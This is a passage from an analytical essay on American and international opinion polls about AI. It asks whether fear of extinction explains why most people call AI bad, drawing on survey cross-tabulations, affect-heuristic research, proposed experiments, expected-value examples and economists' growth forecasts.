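Other experts give high probabilities to much smaller catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing others' answers. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much money. An expert could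 expect a loss of that size from AI-assisted cyberattacks and still think that AI will add far more to the economy over the same five years.

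## What the public thinks, and whether fear of catastrophe explains it

Most AI researchers think advanced AI is more likely to turn out well than badly, but most Americans think AI is bad for society. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% called it bad, including 17% who chose "extremely bad", and 42% called it good, including 2% who chose "extremely good". One-third of respondents saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, which could be why so many people call AI bad. But 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Some people may also have rated the risks high because they already disliked AI.

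### The verdict in six polls

Pollsters who word the question differently also get more negative answers than positive ones. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey, conducted with Bentley University, that asked whether AI does more harm than good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, and YouGov (2026) asked about its effects on society. The Pew figures below come from Roser's comparison of American surveys.

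| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Asked about | Negative | Equal or mixed | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 6–9 | Effects on society | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| Gallup | May 4–11 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | Concern or excitement | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 53% | Not offered | 34% |
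| ABC News | October 9–13 | Good or bad for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

People tend to rate AI's effects on themselves more favourably than its effects on society. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but only 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good for them. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar gap in a Fox News poll, in which 50% of voters called AI good in day-to-day life but only 37% called it good for society. Extinction would be bad for the respondent too, so the ABC respondents who called AI bad for society but not for themselves, at least 8% of Americans, are probably not thinking of a disaster they expect to be killed by. But the gap may depend on how far ahead people look. *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (Pew Research Center, 2026) finds that, over the next 20 years,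 more people expect a negative than a positive impact on themselves as well.

Large majorities want AI to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 24–28 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) likewise reports that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

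If 77% of people want AI slowed or stopped and 42% call it good for society, at least 19% hold both views, assuming the two polls describe the same public. The two views are consistent, because a delay could cut the risk while giving up only a little of the gain.

Opinion varies widely between countries. In spring 2025 Pew asked its concerned-or-excited question in 25 of them. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Human extinction would kill Koreans and Americans alike, so fear of it could explain this difference only if Koreans thought it much less likely or thought about it much less. Differences in trust, job security or enthusiasm for technology seem at least as plausible an explanation.

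### What 57 minus 33 can show

A high perceived risk of extinction can't fully explain why most Americans call AI bad. In the ABC poll, at least 24% of Americans call AI bad without seeing such a risk, or about two in five of those who call it bad. This minimum assumes that everyone who sees a high risk also calls AI bad. If some of them call it good, the share is larger.

Fear of extinction could still explain most of the negative opinion of AI. If the 33% who fear extinction all call AI bad now, and would all call it good without that fear, the share calling it bad would fall from 57% to 24%, and a large majority would call it good. At the other extreme, people who fear extinction might be no more likely than anyone else to call AI bad. About 19% of Americans (57% of the 33%) would then hold both views, and there would be no sign that the fear affected their judgement. The 33% and 57% totals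 are compatible with both possibilities.

The 24% could also include people like Joel, who might not describe his 10% as "high". So some people who didn't choose "high risk" may still have reached their verdict by thinking about extinction.

But only 17% called AI extremely bad, so at least 16% of Americans see a high risk of human extinction and did not choose that answer. They are about half or more of those who see a high risk. Anyone who multiplied a high probability by the loss of all human life would surely pick the worst answer on the scale. These respondents may use "high" to mean something like 2%, or may think AI's benefits are enormous. A simpler explanation is that many of them answered each question without considering the other.

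The poll's results by party look at first like better evidence for the catastrophe explanation.

| Party | AI is bad for society | High risk of extinction | High risk of more inequality | High risk of losing the ability to decide without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 63% | 40% | 66% | 68% |
| Independents | 58% | 34% | 57% | 63% |
| Republicans | 47% | 24% | 36% | 55% |

Democrats are 16 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call AI bad, and also 16 points more likely to see a high risk of extinction. But they are 30 points more likely to see a high risk of rising inequality, and 13 points more likely to worry that people will become unable to make their own decisions. Any of these fears could explain why more Democrats call AI bad, as could something else that divides the parties, such as their feelings about the companies and politicians promoting AI.

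Quinnipiac's figures are even harder to connect. In September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. At least 20% were therefore concerned about survival but did not expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. These views are consistent, because someone can find AI useful every day and still worry about future AI.

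Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. Humans were the greater worry for 52% and AI agents for 33%, so many people who fear a catastrophe may not be thinking about loss of control.

### Jobs, dependence and missing benefits

Cross-tabulations are more informative than totals because they show how people who gave one answer responded to another question. YouGov (2026) includes one on worry about jobs, from a poll on May 9–11. Among Americans who were very worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on, 74% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 48% of those who were somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those who weren't worried at all.

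This relationship is strong, but a third of the people with no worries about their family's jobs were still pessimistic, so that worry isn't the whole explanation either. A similar table for extinction would be useful. For example, if 74% of people who saw a high risk of extinction called AI bad, 49% of everyone else would have to do so to reach the ABC poll's total of 57%. Even if fear of extinction caused the entire difference between the two groups, it would add only about eight points to the total.

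Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, commissioned a much larger survey in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov showed 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms from AI and asked which worried them. Job loss came first at 64%, followed by becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism worried more people than AI "going rogue" did. Every harm outside the top three worried at least a quarter of respondents but fewer than half, so the share worried about AI going rogue is between 25% and 50%.

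Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so a mild worry about jobs counts the same as a terror of rogue AI. The ranking therefore shows how common each fear is, not how much it affects people's overall judgement. The 52,000 people interviewed came from an online panel that people choose to join. Roser leaves such panels out of his comparison because they can be badly biased, and a large sample doesn't remove that bias.

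The same person can also hold several fears. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also mentions "Terminator", the film in which robots come back and kill people, and adds that "people relate to that". If he called AI bad, a pollster could count him as evidence for either explanation.

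Annenberg's survey suggests that people's expected gains matter as much as their fears. It compared people who hadn't used AI in the past month with those who used it many times or almost every day. The medical figures are from February and March 2026, and the other figures are from June and July.

| Expected impact over the next ten years | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| On the US: negative | 54% | 29% |
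| On jobs: negative | 58% | 57% |
| On privacy and data security: negative | 68% | 69% |
| On education and skills: positive | 14% | 44% |
| On medical research: positive | 31% | 72% |

Heavy users of AI are as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy, but only about half as likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country. The two groups differ mainly in the benefits they expect, just as researchers and the public do. Heavy users may have seen AI's benefits by using it, or people who already liked AI may have chosen to use it more.

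Worry about their own jobs doesn't explain why young people are so negative either. In February and March, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 told Annenberg they were worried about losing work to AI, compared with 29% of those under 30. But 53% of the younger group were negative about AI's impact on the country, compared with 47% of the older group. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also reports that adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. They may be thinking about careers they haven't started yet, or about something other than work.

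Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, including utility bills and competition with China, but not about extinction. Its results can show that everyday benefits and harms explain much of people's judgements of AI, but not how those effects compare with the effect of catastrophic risk.

### Opinion soured before the warnings

Most of the measured fall in public opinion of AI happened before September 2026, when staff at AI companies publicly warned that the technology could escape human control and some of the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. If fear of catastrophe drives the public's view of AI, one might expect the fall to have come soon after these warnings.

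Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) records how many voters thought AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports how answers to Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life changed.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service: "good" minus "bad" | +20 points, July 2025 | +1 point, December 2025 |
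| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39%, May 2026 |
| Bloomberg Law, on Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |

When Quinnipiac repeated its question in September, after the warnings, the figure had fallen from 55% to 53%. That change is well within sampling error, so opinion could have moved slightly in either direction, but a large, immediate effect on answers to that question is unlikely. However, the question is about day-to-day life, and people could have become much more afraid of extinction while still expecting their daily lives to stay pleasant. No pollster seems to have asked ABC's question about whether AI is good or bad for society in the same words just before and just after the warnings.

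Fear about jobs did rise as judgements of AI became more negative. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to cut jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education also rose, from 54% to 64%. In Gallup's polling, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79%. Among adults under 30, that share rose by 13 points, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points.

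An earlier period fits the catastrophe explanation better. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. More people also expected AI to have a negative effect on society, while fewer thought it would cut the number of jobs in their own industry. We would expect this pattern if fear of extinction, rather than worry about jobs, were making people more negative about AI. But several other concerns about AI also grew slightly over those three months, and people can become less worried about jobs in their own industry while worrying more about jobs in others.

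We can't tell from the available figures whether fear of extinction rose in September 2026, because they come from different questions. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 22% of Americans agreed that AI was an existential threat and 50% disagreed. Quinnipiac's figure in September was 73%, more than three times as high, but most of the difference probably comes from the wording. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) similarly reads too much into a Politico poll about whether AI could destroy humanity, since people can believe that something could happen without being terrified of it.

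Opinions about AI can also change a lot without changing people's overall judgement of it. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in the early spring and summer of 2026. Opposition to new local data centers rose by about 12 points in those four months, but the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country hardly changed. Anger can also grow while worry stays about the same. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, before the September warnings.

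### When dislike comes first

Fear of catastrophe may lead people to call AI bad, but people who already dislike AI may also rate its risks higher for that reason.

Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people rely on a quick feeling that something is good or bad. People who rate a technology's risks as high usually rate its benefits as low, even though high risks and high benefits often go together in reality, because people tend to abandon things that are dangerous and useless. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked this pattern of judgement to how strongly people liked or disliked the technology.

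Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested the idea with experiments in 2000. When people had to answer quickly, the inverse relationship between their estimates of risk and benefit became stronger. In a second experiment, people read about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risks, although they had read nothing new about the risks. Information about risk also changed people's estimates of benefit.

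Suppose a pollster asks a woman how high the risk of human extinction from AI is. She is tired of arguing with her bank's chatbot, and her nephew can't find a first job. She has never worked through Carlsmith's six steps and has no past extinctions to go by, so she relies on her feeling about AI, which is bad, and answers "high". Her answer would match her negative view of AI in a cross-tabulation, but evidence that extinction was very unlikely wouldn't make her think AI was good, because she would still have to deal with the chatbot and her nephew would still be looking for work.

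Anthropic found that people who use AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on its list. A general liking for AI would produce this result. Anthropic suggests that the pattern reflects the outlook of early adopters of technology.

Other results show people making finer distinctions. Heavy AI users in the Annenberg surveys liked AI much more than non-users did, but were just as negative about jobs and privacy. In the same surveys, 57% of Americans expected a positive impact on medical research, while only 17% or 18% expected one on the country overall. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that nearly half of Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but about half disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. If people simply disliked everything about AI, their answers would not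 vary this much. But people know something about jobs and medicine and almost nothing about the odds of extinction, so they are more likely to rely on a feeling when asked about extinction.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how closely people's ratings of AI's risk, benefit and value go together. Philipp Brauner and colleagues gave 1,100 people in Germany 71 statements about what AI might do in the future, in areas from medicine to warfare. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. The researchers then used regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with several others, to predict the overall value from the other ratings.

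Risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the differences in value between the statements. With risk held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in benefit raised a statement's predicted value by 0.71 standard deviations. The same increase in risk, with benefit held constant, lowered it by 0.50. Benefit therefore mattered somewhat more than risk, which fits the American results for heavy users and non-users.

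The 96% figure is high partly because it compares statements by their average ratings, and averaging across many people removes most of the disagreement between them. It shows that the public considers risky developments bad, but not that a person who fears AI more than her neighbor will value it less. It also doesn't show whether participants worked out each value from the risks and benefits, as in the break-even formula, or started with a feeling about killer robots and chose all three ratings to match.

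Brauner and colleagues found no significant relationship between how good or bad participants thought a development would be and how likely they thought it was. This is consistent with people taking probability into account, because an unlikely disaster would be just as bad if it happened. Probability should matter when someone combines all the possible developments into an overall judgement of AI.

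### Changing the fear to see whether the verdict follows

Even a perfect table comparing people's fear of extinction with their judgement of AI could not show which comes first. If 80% of people who feared extinction called AI bad and only 45% of the others did, the fear might have caused the judgement, the judgement might have caused the fear, or distrust of technology companies might have caused both. In March, CBS News (2026) found that people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it. CBS News wrote that the second view "perhaps naturally follows" from the first, and it was right to be cautious, because the finding does not show which view came first.

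Statistical controls help only a little. Comparing people of the same age, party and income rules out some other explanations, but a researcher would also need to control for how much people liked AI in the first place, which is nearly the same as their judgement of whether it is good for society. Interviewing the same people repeatedly, as Annenberg did, would be better. If people who became more afraid of extinction in the spring turned against AI in the summer, and the reverse didn't happen, that would be some evidence that the fear came first, though a news story could still have changed both at different speeds.

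Researchers can avoid most of these problems by deciding at random who receives frightening information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich came close to the experiment needed here in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, which means they published their plan before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose their analysis to suit the results. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and some about its benefits.

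The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but, contrary to what critics of such headlines had predicted, no less concerned about present harms. As in Anthropic's survey, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic ones.

A few headlines can therefore change how much people say they fear catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether one fear reduces another, not whether fear of catastrophe changes people's overall judgement of AI. Still, concern about present harms stayed stable, which suggests that the headlines did not work by making people dislike AI in general. If they had, concern about bias and misinformation should have risen too, unless it was already so high that it had little room to rise.

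A follow-up study could randomly assign participants to receive credible evidence that the risk of extinction is high, credible evidence that it is low, or something unrelated to AI. Everyone would then estimate the risk, rate several ordinary harms and benefits, and say whether AI is good or bad for society. The group given reassuring evidence would be especially useful, because if its members sharply lowered their risk estimates but still called AI bad, their judgement did not depend on fear of extinction.

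Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the alarming evidence raised the share of people who saw a high risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and half of the people it persuaded came to see AI as bad for society. The share calling AI bad would rise by five points, and each group would need about 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If only one in ten of those persuaded changed their verdict, the rise would be one point, and each group would need about 38,000 people.

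To test the affect heuristic, researchers could give a random half of participants a report about data centers raising electricity bills, which has no bearing on human survival, and then ask everyone for the chance that AI will cause extinction. If the people who read the report gave higher estimates, the public's estimates of this risk would at least partly reflect how annoyed people are with AI.

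## What changes when catastrophe is set aside

Asking people what they would think of AI if catastrophe were set aside is an easier way than an experiment to find out how much their verdict depends on it. Joel, who calls AI bad because of his 10% estimate of catastrophe, would probably say he would fully support it. But the question is ambiguous. He might imagine looking back from 2100 and learning that no catastrophe had happened. He might imagine that engineers had worked out how to make even the most powerful AI safe. Or he might imagine that AI never became powerful enough to be dangerous, in which case many of the benefits he hopes for would be missing too.

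### One set of numbers, three answers

Suppose AI is equally likely to become powerful or to stay weak. Powerful AI makes the world 10 units better than the baseline if it goes well, but it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Weak AI makes the world 1 unit better and can't cause a catastrophe.

| What Joel imagines | Calculation | Value of AI |
|---|---|---|
| He learns that no catastrophe happened | (40% × 10 + 50% × 1) / 90% | 5.0 |
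| Powerful AI is as likely as before, but safe | 50% × 10 + 50% × 1 | 5.5 |
| AI stays weak | 1 | 1 |

The expected value of AI is lower after learning that no catastrophe happened than it would be if powerful AI were made safe, because the absence of a catastrophe is also evidence that AI stayed weak. Only powerful AI can cause a catastrophe, so learning that none happened raises the chance that AI stayed weak from 50% to 56%. The gap between the two values grows as powerful AI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe. If that likelihood were 80%, the expected value would be 2.5 after learning that no catastrophe happened, but 5.5 if powerful AI were made safe. The people who fear AI most therefore have the most reason to ask whether a pollster wants them to suppose that no catastrophe happened or that powerful AI is safe.

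In the break-even formula, G is 5.0, the average over all futures without a catastrophe. The example also fits Joel's other numbers. His overall chance of catastrophe is half of 20%, or 10%, and a loss 20 times the gain would be 100. His overall judgement is then 0.9 × 5.0 − 0.1 × 100, or −5.5, although all three values in the table are positive.

The precautions needed to make powerful AI safe would presumably reduce its benefits. If they took away a tenth of those benefits, the 5.5 would fall to 5.0, and stricter precautions would lower it further.

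Joel also has to decide which catastrophes to set aside. If he imagines a century without any catastrophes, he rules out the engineered plague that AI might have prevented as well as the one it might have caused. Someone who values AI mainly as protection against other disasters could then find it less worthwhile.

### How much of the gain needs powerful AI?

Some campaigners against superintelligence think people could avoid the danger and keep most of the benefits. The actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" to pursue superintelligence to get the most from AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, released the statement.

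In the example, he would be wrong about the benefits, because weak AI provides only a tenth of what powerful AI could. But if people could choose between the two, powerful AI would be better only if the loss from a catastrophe, L, was less than 35, because powerful AI would be worth 8 − 0.2L and weak AI would be worth 1. If weak AI could provide 7 of the 10 units, L would have to be less than 5. Most people who think extinction is much worse than success is good would then choose weak AI.

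Nobody knows how the benefits of AI would divide between weak systems and more powerful ones. Someone who expects better tutoring and faster paperwork may think weak systems are enough, while someone who hopes for an end to aging probably doesn't.

### Whose verdict changes

When p is 10% and the loss is ten times the gain, G, the expected value is 0.9G − G, or −0.1G. If no catastrophe happens, the value is +G. Someone with these numbers would judge AI slightly bad overall, but clearly good if she learned that no catastrophe was coming. Joel and Owen would change their verdicts in the same way. Marta and Ruth already call AI good, so they would only become more enthusiastic.

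Ines, a hypothetical teacher, thinks the harm AI does to schools and jobs will outweigh its benefits. Suppose her G is −1, her L is 10 and her p is 10%. Her total is −1.9 with the risk of catastrophe included and −1 without it. She would be relieved to hear that no catastrophe was coming, but she would still call AI bad. Many of the Americans who call AI bad without seeing a high risk of extinction may think like her.

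A person can also go from calling AI good to calling it bad. Tomas, also invented, has a disease that nobody can cure. He thinks today's AI tools do more harm than good and values weak AI at −1, but he hopes that powerful AI will find a treatment. He accepts the gain of 10 and the 20% risk, and puts the loss from a catastrophe at 20. His overall value is +1.5, so he calls AI good. If AI stayed weak, he would be safe from a catastrophe but would call AI bad.

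### The AI Impacts survey without its worst outcome

In 2023, researchers who answered AI Impacts' question about five possible long-run outcomes gave "extremely bad" an average probability of 9%. Without that outcome, the other four total 91%, so rescaling them to 100% raises each average by about a tenth of its value.

The similar survey from 2019 has medians for all five outcomes, so it allows a fuller calculation. The table shows these medians scaled to add up to 100%, with and without the worst outcome.

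| Outcome | With all five | Without "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 27% |
| On balance good | 36% | 37% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 22% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 14% |
| Extremely bad | 3% | Excluded |

The two columns look almost the same, but their expected values can differ greatly. Hana scores the best outcome +100 and the milder ones +20 and −20. On that scale, the right-hand column, which leaves out catastrophe, has an expected value of +32. The left-hand column has an expected value of −22 if the worst outcome is 20 times as bad as the best is good. If the worst outcome is only as bad as the best is good, that value is +29, and leaving out catastrophe makes little difference.

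The 2023 average of 9% gives the worst outcome more weight. If researchers had divided the other 91% in the same proportions as in 2019, AI would count as bad overall once the worst outcome was more than about 3.2 times as bad as the best was good. With the worst outcome left out, AI would still be worth +32.

A reader who learned that no catastrophe had happened should also change how much she trusts each researcher. Suppose one had put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%. The first considered survival about twice as likely as the second did, so if the reader trusted them equally before, she should now trust the first about twice as much as the second. If the first also expected larger benefits from AI, her estimate of those benefits should rise too.

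Dropping "extremely bad" also removes any other terrible futures that respondents counted in that category, such as a permanent world dictatorship, so AI looks better than it would if only extinction were ruled out. The effect may be small. Grace and colleagues note that the answers were close to those on questions about extinction and permanent disempowerment, which suggests that respondents mostly had such outcomes in mind. On the other hand, someone could have put a plague that kills a tenth of humanity under "on balance bad", and the recalculation would still include it.

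Many milder harms would also remain if catastrophe were set aside. In the same survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information over the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 71% for worsening inequality.

### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

People who agree to leave catastrophe out still disagree widely about G. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. Respondents forecast what they actually expected to happen, and also what would happen if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, finishes years of research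 in months or days, and can control a robot in almost any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

| Group | Yearly growth expected for 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The economists estimate that rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. They also expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing roughly half of that decline, or about 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

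In Jones's one-step formula with a curvature of 2, a gain of 25% justifies only a 3.2% chance of extinction, compared with 13% for a tenfold increase in consumption. The 25% figure slightly understates AI's benefit, because the economists' ordinary forecast already includes some of it. It also leaves out any gain in health, which Jones found can matter much more than growth. In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 48% placed curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, more than twice the share who chose technological progress.

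The economists' forecasts formally allow for catastrophe, since the instructions told anyone who expected human economic activity to have ceased to enter −100% growth. But the published figures are medians, and a small chance of disaster barely changes a median. A forecaster might, for example, see a 10% chance that humanity will be extinct by 2045. Her median across all futures would then be the 44th percentile of the futures in which people survive, so she might enter 3.3% growth instead of 3.5%. An estimate of AI's expected value would have to give extinction its full 10% weight.

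The forecasters' pessimistic figures are more informative. Forecasters were asked for a growth rate so low that there was only a 10% chance of anything worse, so anyone who saw more than a 10% chance of extinction should have entered −100%. For rapid progress, the median economist entered 1.0%. Either most of these economists think extinction is fairly unlikely, or they didn't consider it. Some evidently did consider it, because Karger and colleagues list existential risk among the possible drags on growth that the economists discussed.

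The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI would improve. Two people can therefore agree that powerful AI is coming and will be safe, and still assign very different values to G.

### The view from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* excludes "possible catastrophic risks" from its model. In its extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work on its own and yearly growth reaches 15%. American GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but workers' share of it falls from about 60% to 45%, so their total income barely changes. Someone who cares mainly about wages could therefore put G near zero even without any risk of catastrophe.

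In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to American adults and Anthropic's staff. They found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

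PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. It reports that when the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest share of this gap.

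In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The employees therefore weren't simply more optimistic, since an employee could expect both a larger gain and larger ordinary harms than someone outside the company. Employees use the newest systems every day, which may make them better judges of what is coming, but they also have more reason than most people to believe in their company's product.

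Many economists would find growth of 17.1% a year hard to believe. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. They calculated that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year, slightly less than the employees' answers imply for 2030.

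Some of the gap between such figures comes from the method. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth forecast, the median for the five years to 2030 was 2.4%, less than half the figure Anthropic's model produced from a different sample's beliefs about AI. Many people apparently expect impressive AI but don't expect it to raise GDP much, or haven't connected the two.

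### Approval on condition of safety

Pollsters have asked, usually indirectly, whether people would accept advanced AI if it were safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current, largely unregulated approach.

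The 64% would not necessarily welcome superintelligence once it was safe, because "not until it is safe" only makes safety a requirement. Ines could agree with the statement and still oppose safe superintelligence because of what it would do to schools. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated what the other figure shows when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", because people who don't support the status quo can include some who have no opinion.

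Many respondents may also doubt that anyone will make AI safe. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans expect companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. When asked to assume that AI is safe, some of these people will instead judge the future they expect.

Proof that AI is safe might not win people over, even if they believed it. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that a majority would want a person to look at medical scans as well, even if the AI tool had been proven better at reading them. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of the lack of trust in AI throughout the poll.

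A direct test would be to ask the same people to judge AI twice, once counting every outcome and once assuming no catastrophe. None of the ABC, Pew, LEAP and AI Impacts surveys includes both versions of a question about AI's overall effect. The AI Impacts question comes closest, because anyone with the individual answers can drop the worst outcome from each. But respondents don't give their own values for the outcomes, so the result would be a new set of probabilities rather than a second judgement.

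A paired question would need careful wording. "Suppose you learned in 2100 that AI had caused no catastrophe" leaves open how powerful AI became. "Suppose scientists had made superintelligence completely safe" implies that AI became superintelligent, while "suppose AI never became much more capable than it is today" rules that out. Tomas would call AI good if asked either of the first two questions and bad if asked the last.

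### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written two long essays, one about the benefits of powerful AI and one about its dangers. The first, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), covers advances in medicine, economic development, peace and other areas. The second, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), describes the first as a dream of a civilization "where the risks had been addressed" and people used powerful AI "with skill and compassion" to improve everyone's lives.

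This judgement is conditional on far more than survival. It assumes that powerful AI is safe, that people use it wisely, and that they share its benefits. These assumptions exclude most of what worries Ines, as well as what worries Joel. A reader can find every prediction in the essay plausible, given its assumptions, and still think AI will be bad for society.

The 2026 essay turns to the risks, but Amodei says nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He says his concerns could turn out to be moot if AI advances much more slowly than he expects, or if it advances quickly but some or all of the dangers don't appear. Either outcome would mean less risk of catastrophe, but slow progress would also delay or prevent much of what he hoped for in the first essay.

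Together, the essays describe a large gain and several routes to a large loss without saying how likely the loss is. A reader who wants an overall judgement has to supply that probability. At the 25% that the Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Amodei, AI is good only if the loss is less than three times the gain.

Amodei's more recent remarks don't narrow this down much. In September 2026, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res is a harsh critic of the company, and the phrase could describe 2% or 25%. In the same interview, Amodei said he agreed more than he disagreed with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher (Hindustan Times, *Could AI kill humans?*,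 2026). That month he also told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026), which fits either probability, since a delay can be worthwhile at both.

### A future that survives but disappoints

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that people who worry about the long-term future pay too much attention to whether humanity survives and too little to how good its future will be if it does. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, he argues that a surviving civilization could easily end up with only a small fraction of the value it could have had. Even a rich, peaceful and free civilization could lose most of that value by making one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating enormous numbers of digital minds.

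Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving future would on average be 10% as good as the best one possible. If the best future is worth 100, the expected value is 8. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10, a gain of 2. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80, a gain of 72, which is 36 times as large.

This depends on the best future being vastly better than an ordinary good one. Someone who thinks value levels off as futures improve, as the value of extra consumption does in most of Jones's models, might think that a few billion people living long and contented lives would achieve most of the value of the best future. She would still see survival as the larger problem.

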